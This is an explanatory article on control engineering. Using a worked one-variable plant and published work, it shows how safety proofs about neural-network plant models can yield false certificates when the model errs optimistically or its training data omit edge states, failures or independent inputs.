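# Optimistic learned plant models and false safety proofs

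## What a safety proof about a learned plant model covers

Control engineers divide a controlled machine into a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical system, such as a vehicle, a robot arm or a power grid. The controller is the program that reads the plant's state and picks an input, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The state is the list of numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, that determines how the plant moves next under a given input. Plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which the input changes the state and the new state changes the next input. The unsafe region is the set of all unsafe states, such as every position inside an obstacle. A controller is safe from a given set of starting states if no motion that begins in that set ever enters the unsafe region.

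Tests on the machine can try only a limited number of starting states. A proof covers all of them, but it needs a mathematical description of the plant, and for many plants nobody can write a good one down from physics. Engineers then record the plant in operation and fit a neural network to the recordings. This network, called a learned plant model or surrogate, predicts the next state from the present state and the input. A verifier (software that proves statements about every point in a region, not just about samples) can then analyze the network in place of the plant. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, assume that a neural network represents the plant's transition function and that the verifier knows this network. They call the assumption very general because networks can represent many known systems "exactly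 or approximately". But the proof is about the network, so it may not hold for the plant where the network only approximates it.

### A plant with one state variable

The running example is a plant with a single state variable, x, which might stand for a vehicle's sideways distance from the middle of a road. Time moves in steps, and

next x = 1.1x + u,

where u is the input. Left alone, the plant drifts outwards by a tenth of x at every step. The input cannot exceed 1 in size, because the motor behind it can push no harder. The controller asks for u = −0.3x, a push back towards the middle in proportion to the distance, and wherever the request is larger than 1 in size the plant receives a push of 1. States beyond 15 in size are unsafe.

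Suppose an engineer who knows none of this records the plant with x between −3 and 3 and fits a model. In that range the controller's output never exceeds 0.9 in magnitude, so the recordings don't show the limit, and the fitted model is next x = 1.1x + u with no limit on u. A real network would only approximate this formula, but assuming an exact match keeps the example simple. The learned plant model is exactly right on every state in the data. Substituting the controller's formula for u gives the model's closed loop, next x = 0.8x.

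### Proof by enclosing the reachable set

The reachable set is the set of states the closed loop can reach from the allowed starting states within a given time. For a neural network it is usually too hard to compute exactly, so verifiers compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, no trajectory of the model from those starting states enters that region within that time.

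The verifier works one time step at a time. It starts from a box that holds all the allowed starting states, which in the example is the interval from −12 to 12, and pushes this box through the network layer by layer. Bounding a weighted sum takes only arithmetic. Activation functions, the nonlinear steps that let a network represent curves, are harder to bound. The most common, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For an input z between −12 and 12, the output of ReLU is never below zero and never above the straight line 0.5z + 6, so the verifier uses these two lines in place of ReLU. The last layer produces a box that contains the next state for every state in the first box. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) proves this containment layer by layer for the simplest version of the method, which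 tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. The output box then becomes the input for the next step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verifier, describe how repeating the step produces a reachable tube, a sequence of boxes that covers the model's motion over time.

How tight the boxes are depends on whether the verifier tracks the relation between x and u. For example, the model computes 1.1x + u with x between −12 and 12. Plain intervals treat x and u as unrelated. Since 1.1x can be as large as 13.2 and u as large as 3.6, the upper bound on the sum is 16.8, which is unsafe, and the proof fails. The real maximum is 9.6, because u is negative whenever x is positive. Linear bounds of the CROWN family, which Li and colleagues' verifier uses, keep track of the dependence on x and recover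 0.8x, which gives 9.6. Where the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the box and bounds each piece separately.

These methods now handle plants of a useful size. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool that uses CROWN bounds to enclose the next state of a neural dynamics model at each step. In one benchmark, splitting the box of starting states into eight cut the volume of the computed sets from 91.94 to 27.56. On six coupled simulated quadrotors, a system with 72 state variables, the computed sets over 100 steps were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the sets found by dense sampling.

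In the example, the boxes extend to 12, 9.6, 7.68 and so on, each 0.8 times the size of the one before. Because the second box lies inside the first, every state that starts within 12 stays within 12 and never gets near 15. Control theorists call a set like the first box forward invariant. Without such a set, the verifier stops after a fixed number of steps, and the proof covers only those steps. Wu and colleagues give the example of a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles. Long horizons are hard because looseness in the bounds at each step carries over to the next. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, treats this difficulty as basic to closed loops that contain networks.

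This looseness makes the boxes too large, which may stop a verifier from proving something true about the network but never lets it prove something false about it. The extra width accounts for the verifier's own approximations. It covers the difference between the network and the plant only by luck, so it is not a safety margin for the plant.

### Proof by barrier function

A barrier function assigns a number to every state, chosen so that its values along trajectories rule out any entry into the unsafe region. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that separates all unsafe states from all reachable ones. The function defines a boundary, like a contour line on a map. The starting states lie inside the line, the unsafe region lies outside it, and no trajectory crosses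 it outwards.

B(x) = x² works as a barrier function for the learned plant model. B is at most 144 on starting states with |x| ≤ 12 and at least 225 on unsafe states. Each step of the model's closed loop multiplies x² by 0.64, so B never rises along a trajectory and cannot get from 144 or below to 225. The proof requires checking only a few inequalities about single steps, with no simulation, and its conclusion holds for all time.

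Li and colleagues give the continuous-time version, in which the safe set consists of the states where a function h is at least zero. The condition is that the rate of change of h along the closed loop is at least −αh(x), for some positive constant α. So h may decrease, but the maximum rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, and the state cannot cross the boundary. The verifier checks this single inequality over a box of states, using the same kind of bounds as for reachable sets.

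The hard part is finding the barrier function. Some researchers use an optimisation program to search among polynomials. Kranzlmüller and colleagues train a second neural network to be the barrier, with a training loss designed so that a loss of zero is itself the proof. Whatever the method, one of the inequalities depends on the next state, and in a proof about a learned plant model, the learned model supplies that state.

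### The same starts on the plant

The running example now has two correct proofs that every trajectory starting within 12 stays within 12. But when the plant itself starts at 12, the controller commands −3.6 and the actual input is only −1, so the next state is 13.2 − 1 = 12.2.

| Step | Learned plant model | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 7.68 | 12.42 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 12.66 |
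| 5 | 3.93 | 13.22 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 14.29 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 15.19 |

At the tenth step the plant is past 15 and unsafe. The turning point is x = 10, where the outward drift of 0.1x equals the largest push available. If the plant starts closer in, the controller brings x back toward zero, slowly at first and then at the rate the model predicts once x is below about 3.3. If it starts further out, it drifts outward until it is unsafe, and no other controller could prevent this because the motor is already pushing as hard as it can. The proven statement is therefore true of the plant for starts within 10 and false for starts between 10 and 12.

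Both proofs are valid, but the formula they use in place of the plant wrongly puts no limit on u. A proof or statistical guarantee issued for a plant that is in fact unsafe is a false certificate. When the error is in the model, rechecking the mathematics or running a second verifier on the same network will not reveal it.

### Which object the published theorems cover

Some published methods try to prove safety for the plant itself. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, verify controllers trained with a learned plant model. They ask whether all trajectories of the unknown plant from a given set of starting states satisfy the constraints. Since they cannot compute with the unknown plant, they use the learned network plus an error term d, which may take any value in a bounded box D at any state. The method sets each component of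 d to whichever extreme does the most harm and numerically solves a partial differential equation to obtain the tube of reachable states. It can handle curved and irregular sets that boxes fit badly, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The tube covers the trajectories of the network plus errors from D. To cover the plant as well, the proof also needs the plant's motion to differ from the network's by an amount inside D at every state along the way. Gupta and Hwang do not prove this. They assume that one can estimate a box such that, at any state, some d in it brings the model closer to the plant. As worded, this assumption is weaker than the proof needs, because a closer model may still not match the plant. They construct D as a confidence interval for each state variable, computed from the network's errors on validation data (recordings held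 out of training). They treat estimating model error as a separate research problem.

The recipe adds no protection in the running example. The model's error is zero at every validation point, all of which lie between −3 and 3, so D contains only zero and the tube is the same as the one for the network alone. At x = 12, the plant goes to 12.2 and the model goes to 9.6, an error of 2.6.

Gupta and Hwang's experiments went better than that. For a simulated ground robot, the tube with the error box and the tube on the true dynamics both intersected an obstacle, so the controller correctly failed both checks. For a simulated aerial vehicle, the starting states that the method certified as safe were a conservative subset of those the researchers found safe by sampling trajectories. These are fair tests of D, and they were possible because the researchers had the true dynamics of the simulated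 plants. An engineer who needs a learned plant model does not have the true dynamics and so cannot make this comparison.

The barrier method of Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, makes no attempt to cover the plant. The object of their theorem is the process

next x = f(x) + v,

where f is a trained network that stands for plant and controller combined, and v is random noise with a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution, a mean of zero and the same spread at every state. Because of the noise the guarantee is a probability. They look for a function B that meets four conditions, here in their simplest form:

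- B(x) is at least 0 at every state.
- B(x) is at most η on the starting states.
- B(x) is at least 1 on the unsafe states.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x) + β.

The expected value of B then starts no higher than η and rises by at most β per step. The system can enter the unsafe region only if B reaches 1, so by a standard inequality for random processes, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least 1 − (η + βN). To find B, Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into small regions, compute linear bounds on the network over each, and use an optimisation program to find a suitable polynomial that minimises η + βN.

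The theorem covers N steps of the network, including its noise, from every starting state in the chosen set. It has no term for the difference between the network and the plant. The noise does not make up for this, because zero-mean noise averages out, whereas a model that omits an input limit is wrong in the same direction at every step.

Adding noise to the learned plant model helps little in the running example. There the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the starting states are within 12, and B(x) = (x/15)²⁰. On the starting states, B is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115, and β is too small to matter. The theorem then guarantees that the model's state stays within 15 for twenty steps with a probability of at least 98.8%. The plant, started at 12 with the same noise, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of staying within 15 for twenty steps.

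Mazouz and colleagues' own results also show that the certified probability describes the network rather than the plant. They fitted networks of different depths to one simulated pendulum under one controller. The certified probability of staying upright was 0.995 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.124 for a network with five. Cutting the safe set into four times as many regions raised the latter to 0.492. Only the networks and the tightness of the bounds on them had changed. In their case study of a wheeled robot called Husky, the certified network is even further removed from the machine. They trained one network on data from a physics simulator, used it to train a controller network, generated new data from the two combined, and fitted a final network to those data. The certificate covers that final network.

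None of this is a flaw in the theorem, which Mazouz and colleagues state only for neural network dynamic models. Shen and Chou still limit their guarantees this way in 2026, writing that they hold "with respect to the learned dynamics", and suggest that users widen the reachable sets with separately calibrated bounds on model error. Anyone reading such a certificate has to either show that the model is accurate enough for the proof to apply to the real plant, or recognize that nobody has shown it.

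### Optimistic error

Every learned plant model is wrong somewhere, but much of the error does no harm. If the plant in the example returned to the middle faster than predicted, the proof's conclusion would still be true even though it rested on a false formula. The dangerous errors are optimistic ones, which make the plant look safer than it is because it moves further towards the unsafe region than the model predicts. A proof's conclusion can still hold despite some optimistic error if the proof meets its condition with enough margin. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) derives the margin needed for a barrier function to carry over to the true system.

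The three forms of optimistic error are too little drift, too little delay and too little instability in the model. Its closed loop, next x = 0.8x, is enough to illustrate them if we ignore the limit on u.

Drift is the plant's motion before control acts on it. A model underestimates drift when it leaves out a constant push, such as from a crosswind or a slope. Suppose the real plant receives a steady outward push of 3.2 per step that the model lacks. Starting from 12, the state goes to 12.8, then 13.44, and passes 15 at the seventh step. The controller still works as designed, but the plant settles at 16 instead of 0.

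Delay is the time between a command and its effect. Suppose each command takes three steps to arrive and none is on its way at the start. The state goes from 12 to 13.2, then 14.52, then 15.97, and is unsafe before the first command arrives. The model predicts the size and direction of every push correctly, and its only error is in the timing.

Instability is the tendency of a departure to grow. If the plant's own growth factor were 1.35 per step where the model has 1.1, the closed loop would multiply x by 1.05 at each step instead of 0.8, and a start at 12 would pass 15 at the fifth step. The limit on u that the model omits in the running example has the same effect, though only far from the middle. The model and plant agree exactly within about 3.3 of the middle, but beyond 10, x moves outwards at every step in the plant and inwards in the model.

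## How much model error a proof can bear, and in which direction

Model error is the plant's motion minus the model's motion from the same state under the same controller, so it has a direction as well as a size. A proof can bear outward error up to the margin by which it meets its safety condition. Anyone with the proof can calculate this margin without knowing the plant, but the proof holds for the plant only if the actual outward error stays within the margin at every state the proof covers.

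### The signed-error condition

The calculation is cleanest in continuous time. Let h be a barrier function that is positive inside the certified set and zero on its edge. Its gradient, ∇h, is the arrow along which h rises fastest, so at the edge it points inwards. If the model moves the state with velocity f(x), then h changes at the rate ∇h · f(x), where the dot multiplies the two arrows component by component and adds the results. The barrier condition, which the proof establishes at every state in the set, is then

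∇h · f(x) ≥ −αh(x).

The margin m(x) is the left side minus the right side, or ∇h · f(x) + αh(x). The plant moves with velocity f(x) + e(x), where e(x) is the model error, so on the plant h changes at the rate ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · e(x). The barrier condition therefore holds for the plant exactly when

∇h · e(x) ≥ −m(x).

The error's component along the gradient must therefore never fall below minus the margin, and the rest of the error has no effect. Suppose the certified set is a traffic lane and h is the distance to its nearer edge, so the gradient points across the road. An error in the forward motion, whatever its size, is multiplied by zero. It does no harm because the proof has already checked the condition at every state along the edge, including the plant's actual state. A sideways error towards the middle only adds to the margin.

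This works only if h depends on every state variable that affects safety. A vehicle inside its lane may be about to leave it because of its sideways speed, and an error in that speed soon becomes an error in position. If h depended on position alone, the speed error would look harmless, but h would not be a valid barrier for this vehicle even with an exact model.

*A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) builds a theory on this projection. It measures a disturbance by its effect on the rate of change of h instead of by its full size, which gives stronger guarantees when most of the disturbance runs along the boundary. But it uses the absolute size of the projected disturbance, so an inward error counts the same as an outward one.

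### The margin on the running plant

The running example moves in steps, so the condition compares next states instead of velocities. Take h(x) = 12 − |x|, which is positive inside the certified set. For the set to be forward invariant, h must be at least zero at the model's next state, 0.8x. The value of h there, 12 − 0.8|x|, is the margin. At x = 12 the model predicts 9.6, so the margin is 2.4. The plant goes to 12.2, an outward error of 2.6. This exceeds the margin by 0.2, so the plant lands 0.2 outside the set. An inward error would do harm only if it carried the state across the road and out the other side, which at x = 12 takes an error of more than 21.6.

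For x above about 3.3, the outward error is 0.3x − 1. It exceeds the margin only where x is above 11.82, which covers about 1.5% of the starting states, but the proof fails for many more. From x = 11, the first step passes the test, with an error of 2.3 against a margin of 3.2, but the plant moves to 11.1, then 11.21, and eventually above 11.82. Passing the test at a starting state doesn't establish safety unless every state that can follow also passes.

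An engineer could try to certify a smaller or larger set by moving its edge from 12 to c. The margin at the edge is then 0.2c.

| Edge of set | Model's next state | Margin | Outward error | Does the proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Just |
| 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | No |
| 14 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | No |

The changeover at 10 is the plant's true limit of safety. Larger sets have larger margins but still fail, because the margin grows by 0.2 for each unit of distance and the error by 0.3. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, make the same comparison in a much more general setting. They start from the rate at which a controller pulls trajectories together and subtract a multiple of the rate at which model error can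 grow with distance. Their guarantee requires the result to be positive.

The gradient version of the condition needs care in discrete time because it treats h as linear between the predicted and real states. Take h(x) = 144 − x², which describes the same set. At the predicted state 9.6, h is 51.84 and its slope is −19.2, so an outward error of 2.6 appears to lower h by 49.92, which would keep h positive and the proof valid. But at the real state, 12.2, h is −4.84. For a plant that moves in steps, it is safer to evaluate h at the displaced state. For the same reason, a large error along a curved edge can carry the state out of the set in a single step.

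### Room between the certified set and the unsafe region

In the example, the plant can leave the certified set without an accident, because the unsafe region begins at 15. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use this margin. Its controllers are designed on a compressed version of the state, but the result also covers a model of the full state. Let γ be the largest size of the model error and G the steepest slope of h. The barrier condition can then fail by at most Gγ per step. The plant may leave the original set, but it stays inside the slightly larger one where h ≥ −Gγ/α. If the larger set is still safe, so is the plant.

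For h(x) = 12 − |x|, the slope is 1 and one can take α = 1. The enlarged set is then |x| ≤ 12 + γ, which avoids the unsafe region if γ is at most 3. So the proof can bear an error of 2.4 if the plant has to stay within 12, and of 3 if it only has to stay within 15. With an error of exactly 2.6 at every state, the plant would creep out to 13 and stop, short of the unsafe region.

A judge who measured an error of 2.6 at x = 12 might therefore wrongly pass the proof. The bound γ has to hold throughout the enlarged set, which for γ = 2.6 extends to x = 14.6, where the error is 3.38. Raising γ to 3.38 enlarges the set again, and the error at the new edge is larger still. The bound matches the error at the edge only when γ reaches 3.71, which puts the edge at x = 15.71, already in the unsafe region.

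*Latent Safety Filters* recovers a guarantee for the original safe set by building the loss into the barrier, which in effect certifies a smaller set. The barrier inequality then needs checking again at the edge of that smaller set, where the margin may differ, as it does in the table above. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) generalises the idea by using a margin function sized to the mismatch between two systems, so that a barrier verified on the simpler system can keep the more complex one safe without a redesign.

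These margins all account only for error in quantities the model represents. *Latent Safety Filters* constructs a two-variable system in which the model represents only the first variable and predicts it perfectly. Safety also depends on the second variable, which grows on its own and never affects the first. The measured model error stays at zero while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe, so no margin computed from γ would help.

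### How one-step error grows over a horizon

A reachable-set proof has no barrier. It follows the model for T steps, so the judge needs to know how far the plant can be from the model by then. Call the distance between them the gap. It starts at zero. At each step the dynamics stretch the existing gap by a factor of at most L, and the model makes a fresh one-step error of at most e. The gap is therefore at most e after one step, Le + e after two, and after T steps

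e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply Te when L is 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for random as well as deterministic dynamics, and show that for linear deterministic models no smaller bound is possible. Here are the multiples of e for a few values:

| Stretch factor L | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
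|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 57 | 1,164 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 187 | 45,497 |

With L = 1.1 and T = 20, a one-step error e can grow to about 57e. *SJEPA* (2026), which learns compact symbolic laws of motion with a neural part added, gives the same bound and warns that a compact law does not guarantee an L below 1.

L depends heavily on whether the controller uses feedback. Suppose a controller computes its inputs in advance on the model of the running example, starting from 12, and applies them without observing the plant. Any gap between model and plant then grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. After 20 steps the model's state is 0.14, which is 14.86 from the unsafe region, and the proof can bear a one-step error of only 0.26. With feedback, the model's L is 0.8, the gap never exceeds 5e, and the tolerance is 3, as in the barrier calculation.

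But the value of 0.8 comes from the model, so it is valid only if e is measured at the states the plant visits. The bound can also be derived with the plant's stretch factor, and then e must be measured at the states the model predicts. Asadi and colleagues can take the smaller of the two factors because they assume that e holds everywhere. *ATLAS* (2026), a method for planning with world models, gives the first version of the bound, on the conditions that the one-step error bound applies along the true trajectory and that L holds on all the true and predicted states that the proof compares.

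Mixing the two versions produces a false certificate in the running example. Along the model's predicted path from 12, the one-step errors start at 2.6, 1.88 and 1.30 and reach zero at the seventh step. Combining the largest of these with the model's L of 0.8 gives a gap of at most 13, so the plant appears safe. Along the plant's real path, the errors start at 2.6, 2.66 and 2.73 and rise to 3.5 at the edge of the unsafe region. An error of 3.5 gives a possible gap of 17.5, so the proof correctly fails.

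The formula also assumes the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. An omitted input limit produces such errors, so optimistic error can come close to the bound.

Model error compounds because each prediction is fed back into the model. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) avoids this by training a network to predict the state K steps ahead directly from the present state and the planned inputs. This K-step map may be harder to learn as K grows. An accurate prediction of the state at step K is also not enough for a safety proof, which must show that the plant is safe at every step along the way.

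### Why most proofs assume an error ball

Most robust proofs ignore the direction of model error, even though only outward error does harm. They assume that the error lies in a ball, meaning that its size is below a limit and it may point anywhere. Lutkus and colleagues lose the direction when they replace the dot product of gradient and error with the product of their lengths, which is its largest possible value. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) similarly replaces the disturbance with its norm, or length.

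There are decent reasons to describe model error with a single number. The direction of the barrier function's gradient changes from state to state, and the barrier may not exist yet when the engineer measures the error. One number works for any barrier and gives short theorems.

An error ball can make a proof much too conservative. If the plant in the running example went from 12 to 7.0 instead of 9.6, the error would be 2.6, which exceeds the margin of 2.4, and the proof would reject a plant that is safer than its model. The ball also grows with the number of state variables. If each of 72 variables can be wrong by e, the smallest ball that contains all the possible errors has radius 8.5e, even where h depends on only one variable.

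A box with separate error limits for each variable keeps some information about the error's direction. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) uses a value function that, like h, is positive on safe states. The sign of its gradient picks out the harmful end of each variable's range, so the inward half of the box doesn't make the proof any harder. But the ranges are symmetric around zero, as are Gupta and Hwang's, so if a model errs only inwards, the proof must still allow for outward errors that the model never makes.

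A second simplification is to use the same limit on model error at every state. Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. When they ignored model error, the computed safe set included unsafe states. When they used one limit for all states, it had to cover the worst errors anywhere, and the safe set came out empty. With limits that varied by state and input, the set was non-empty and lay inside the true safe set. On a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the controller that ignored model error failed to keep the robot inside the arena from two states in its supposedly safe set. The robust controller, which allowed for model error, succeeded from two nearby states in the robust set.

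Chou and colleagues had the same problem in motion planning. When they applied the largest training error everywhere, the planner found no route in 19 of 50 trials with a simulated car and in all 65 with a simulated quadrotor. Using the average training error made planning possible, but the car strayed further from its plan than the bound allowed in 6 trials and the quadrotor in 14. When the bound grew with distance from the training data, the planner could find routes, and neither vehicle exceeded the bound in any trial.

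### The edge and the middle

The strongest reason to vary the error limit by state is that the margin is smallest near the boundary. At x = 3 in the running example, the model predicts 2.4 and the margin is 9.6. An outward error of 2.6 would put the plant at 5.0, which is 7 inside the edge. The same error at x = 12 breaks the proof. The term αh has the same effect in continuous time, since it adds to the margin in the interior and is zero at the edge.

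Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, propose making a controller's protection against model error strong near the safety boundary and weaker farther from it. They design a controller for a truck following another vehicle, using a simple model that leaves out air drag, rolling resistance, engine dynamics and delays, and test it in a detailed truck simulator while the vehicle ahead brakes from 15 metres per second to a stop. Without protection, the truck avoids a crash but comes closer than the safe distance. A strong enough constant protective term keeps the truck safe but leaves long gaps even at steady speed, which would probably invite other drivers to cut in. A term that fades with distance from the boundary keeps the truck safe without the long gaps.

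### Pessimistic error

Learned models can also be pessimistic, predicting more outward motion than the plant makes. If the model in the running example had a growth factor of 1.35 where the plant has 1.1, its closed loop would be 1.05x, moving outwards at every step, and no proof would succeed, even though the plant would be safe with the input limit removed. The engineer would lose the proof, or would switch to a more cautious controller and lose performance. Setting the error limit too high has the same effect, as with Wang and colleagues' empty safe set and the car that could not find a route. These losses matter, but none of them is a false certificate, because a proof that succeeds on a pessimistic model also holds for the plant.

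The same model error can be pessimistic near one boundary and optimistic near another. Suppose a constant push of 1 to the right acts on the plant but is missing from the model. Near the left edge, the push is inward and makes the plant safer than predicted. Near the right edge, it uses up 1 of the margin of 2.4. A model can therefore be pessimistic on average, or in most tested states, and still be optimistic at the edge the plant is approaching.

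## What the training data leave out

A learned plant model gets its predictions from recordings, so before testing the model, a judge can look for optimistic error by comparing the recordings with what the proof covers. The proof covers every state in the certified set, together with the input the controller picks there. The recordings contain fewer states and inputs. Where they lack a pair that the proof relies on, the model's prediction is a guess that was never corrected against data.

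Ordinary engineering practice tends to put these gaps where the danger is, which makes them more harmful than random gaps would be. Operators keep away from the edge of the safe region. When a run fails, the recording system stops or staff discard the data. Most plants also run under a controller that masks how they would behave without it.

### States that operators avoid

In the running example, x stays between −3 and 3 in the recordings while the certified set runs from −12 to 12, so the data cover a quarter of the set. Coverage shrinks quickly with more state variables. If six variables each stay in the middle quarter of their range, the recordings cover at most one part in 4,096 of the certified volume, and the missing part includes the whole edge, where the margin is smallest. Operators have good reasons to stay near the middle. They don't want to overturn a truck to collect data, and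 a person teaching a robot arm tries to do the task cleanly.

An audit has to check whether the training data include the pairs of state and input that the proof relies on. A car's logs may include high speeds and sharp steering but never both at once. In the running example, this check reveals the problem without any knowledge of the plant. The largest recorded input is 0.9, but the controller commands 3.6 at x = 12, so the proof relies on the model's prediction for an input larger than any in the data. That prediction isn't necessarily wrong (with a stronger motor, the model would have been right at 12 too), but the check shows the judge which prediction to verify.

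For a larger plant, the engineer can sample states across the certified set, compute the controller's input at each one, and measure the distance from that state and input to the nearest recorded pair. Chou and colleagues build on a similar measurement in their error bound, which grows with distance from the training data. Sampling only along the model's trajectories isn't enough. Starting from 12, the model returns to the recorded states by the seventh step, but the plant never does.

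### Recordings that end at the failure

Many machines have an interlock that shuts them down when some quantity passes a limit, and the recording often stops at the same time. Elsewhere, staff delete failed runs because they seem useless for training. In *MiraBench*, a benchmark for learned robot simulators, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all robot training sets exclude failures. They object that the field treats this as a norm of data collection and never measures its effects.

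Filters can also unintentionally remove records of dangerous events. When preparing training data for a robot simulator in *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) discard sequences in which a command changes far more than usual between two steps, because they attribute such jumps to sensor or logging faults. This makes sense for a model meant to learn from clean demonstrations, but an emergency stop or an operator's late correction could cause the same kind of jump. An auditor should therefore check what such a filter removed.

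Stopping the recording at a limit also biases the data that remain. Suppose the plant has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an interlock ends the recording when x passes 12, without saving the state that tripped it. From x = 12, the plant moves to 12.2 on average. A step from there stays in the data only if the noise pushes the plant back by at least 0.2, which happens about 2.3% of the time. These surviving steps end at 11.96 on average, so a model that fits them well predicts that the plant moves inwards from x = 12, although on average it moves outwards.

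Because of the same interlock, the recordings can't be used to check the proof. According to the proof, every step that starts within 12 ends within 12. Every recorded step fits this because the interlock removed the ones that didn't.

Deleting whole failed runs removes even more data. Without noise, every run of the plant that starts beyond 10 drifts outwards and fails, and every run that starts within 10 returns to the middle. If staff keep only the successful runs, the data contain no states beyond 10, and every recorded step moves inwards. The model's predictions between 10 and 12 then depend on how it extrapolates. They would be right if it continued the trend between 3.3 and 10, but would lead to the false certificate again if it continued the trend from the middle.

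An auditor can compare the number of runs that operators started with the number saved, and ask who removed the rest and why. The auditor can also plot how many recorded states lie at each distance from a limit, since a sharp cut-off just inside the limit suggests that the data were filtered. Engineers should keep the last state before a shutdown even if the next one is missing. Statisticians call such a record censored because it gives only a bound on the missing value, in this case that the plant went past the limit. The record is evidence against any model that confidently predicts the plant stays within the limit from that state.

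### Logs from a plant under control

Recordings made only under u = −0.3x can't determine the plant's formula, even in the range they cover. The first section assumed that the engineer's fit to the recordings recovered that formula.

Suppose the engineer fits next x = ax + bu, where a describes the drift and b the effect of the input. In every record u equals −0.3x, so the fitted formula reduces to next x = (a − 0.3b)x. The plant's records all satisfy next x = 0.8x. The data therefore fix only one combination of the two numbers:

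a − 0.3b = 0.8.

The true values, a = 1.1 and b = 1, satisfy this equation. So do a = 0.8 and b = 0, which would mean the input does nothing, and a = 0.5 and b = −1, which would mean it has the opposite effect. Millions more records would give the same equation. Noise in the plant's motion doesn't help determine a and b either, because the controller still sets u to exactly −0.3x.

The fitting procedure often ends at whichever of these pairs has the smallest a² + b². Gradient descent, which adjusts a and b little by little to reduce the error, ends there if it starts from zero, and a slight penalty on large weights gives almost the same pair. That pair is a = 0.8/1.09 ≈ 0.734 and b ≈ −0.3 × 0.734 ≈ −0.220.

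This model predicts the logs perfectly, but neither number is close to the truth. With a = 0.734, the plant left alone would move 27% closer to the middle at each step, when really it moves 10% further away. The negative b means that a push to the left would move the plant to the right. The two errors cancel as long as u = −0.3x, so a proof about that controller, within the range of the data, is correct. Suppose the engineer instead verifies a different controller, u = −kx. If we ignore the limit on u, x is multiplied at each step by the following factors:

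| k | Model | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (motor off) | 0.734 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.756 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.778 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 (as logged) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.844 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.1 |

The model's factor differs from the plant's by 1.22 times the change in k. The model is optimistic for controllers weaker than the logged one and pessimistic for stronger ones. The worst case in the table is turning the motor off, which an engineer might well consider to save power. In that case, the barrier function x² shrinks by nearly half at each step under the model, so a verifier would certify every start within 12. On the plant, a start at 12 becomes unsafe at the third step, and even a start at 1 passes 15 at the 29th.

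This model would mislead the engineer even if they knew about the motor's limit. At x = 12 the original controller would apply its maximum push of −1, and the model would predict a next state of 0.734 × 12 + 0.22 = 9.03, well inside the set. With the right a and b the same calculation gives 12.2, and the proof correctly fails.

The problem extends beyond straight-line models. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for models that predict whether an action will succeed. If the recorded action is always a function of the recorded situation, then for every model that uses both, there is a model that ignores the action and fits the training data equally well. This second model is the first with the action replaced by the function that produced it. Xu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that a trained network will ignore the action,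 since related situations may still supply information about other actions.

An auditor can easily check logs for this gap by fitting the input as a function of the state and examining the residual. If the residual is close to zero, the data can't separate the plant's drift from the effect of its input, and any proof about a new controller depends on how the model happened to separate them during training.

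### What test signals cure

The remedy is an input that doesn't follow from the state. Suppose the engineer adds a small random test signal d, so that u = −0.3x + d. The fitted formula becomes

next x = (a − 0.3b)x + bd,

and the response to d now gives b by itself. Without noise, two steps are enough. From x = 2 the plant goes to 1.6 when d is 0 and to 1.7 when d is 0.1. The extra push of 0.1 moved the plant by 0.1, so b = 1, and a = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Switching between two controllers also works, because logs under u = −0.5x would add a second equation, a − 0.5b = 0.6.

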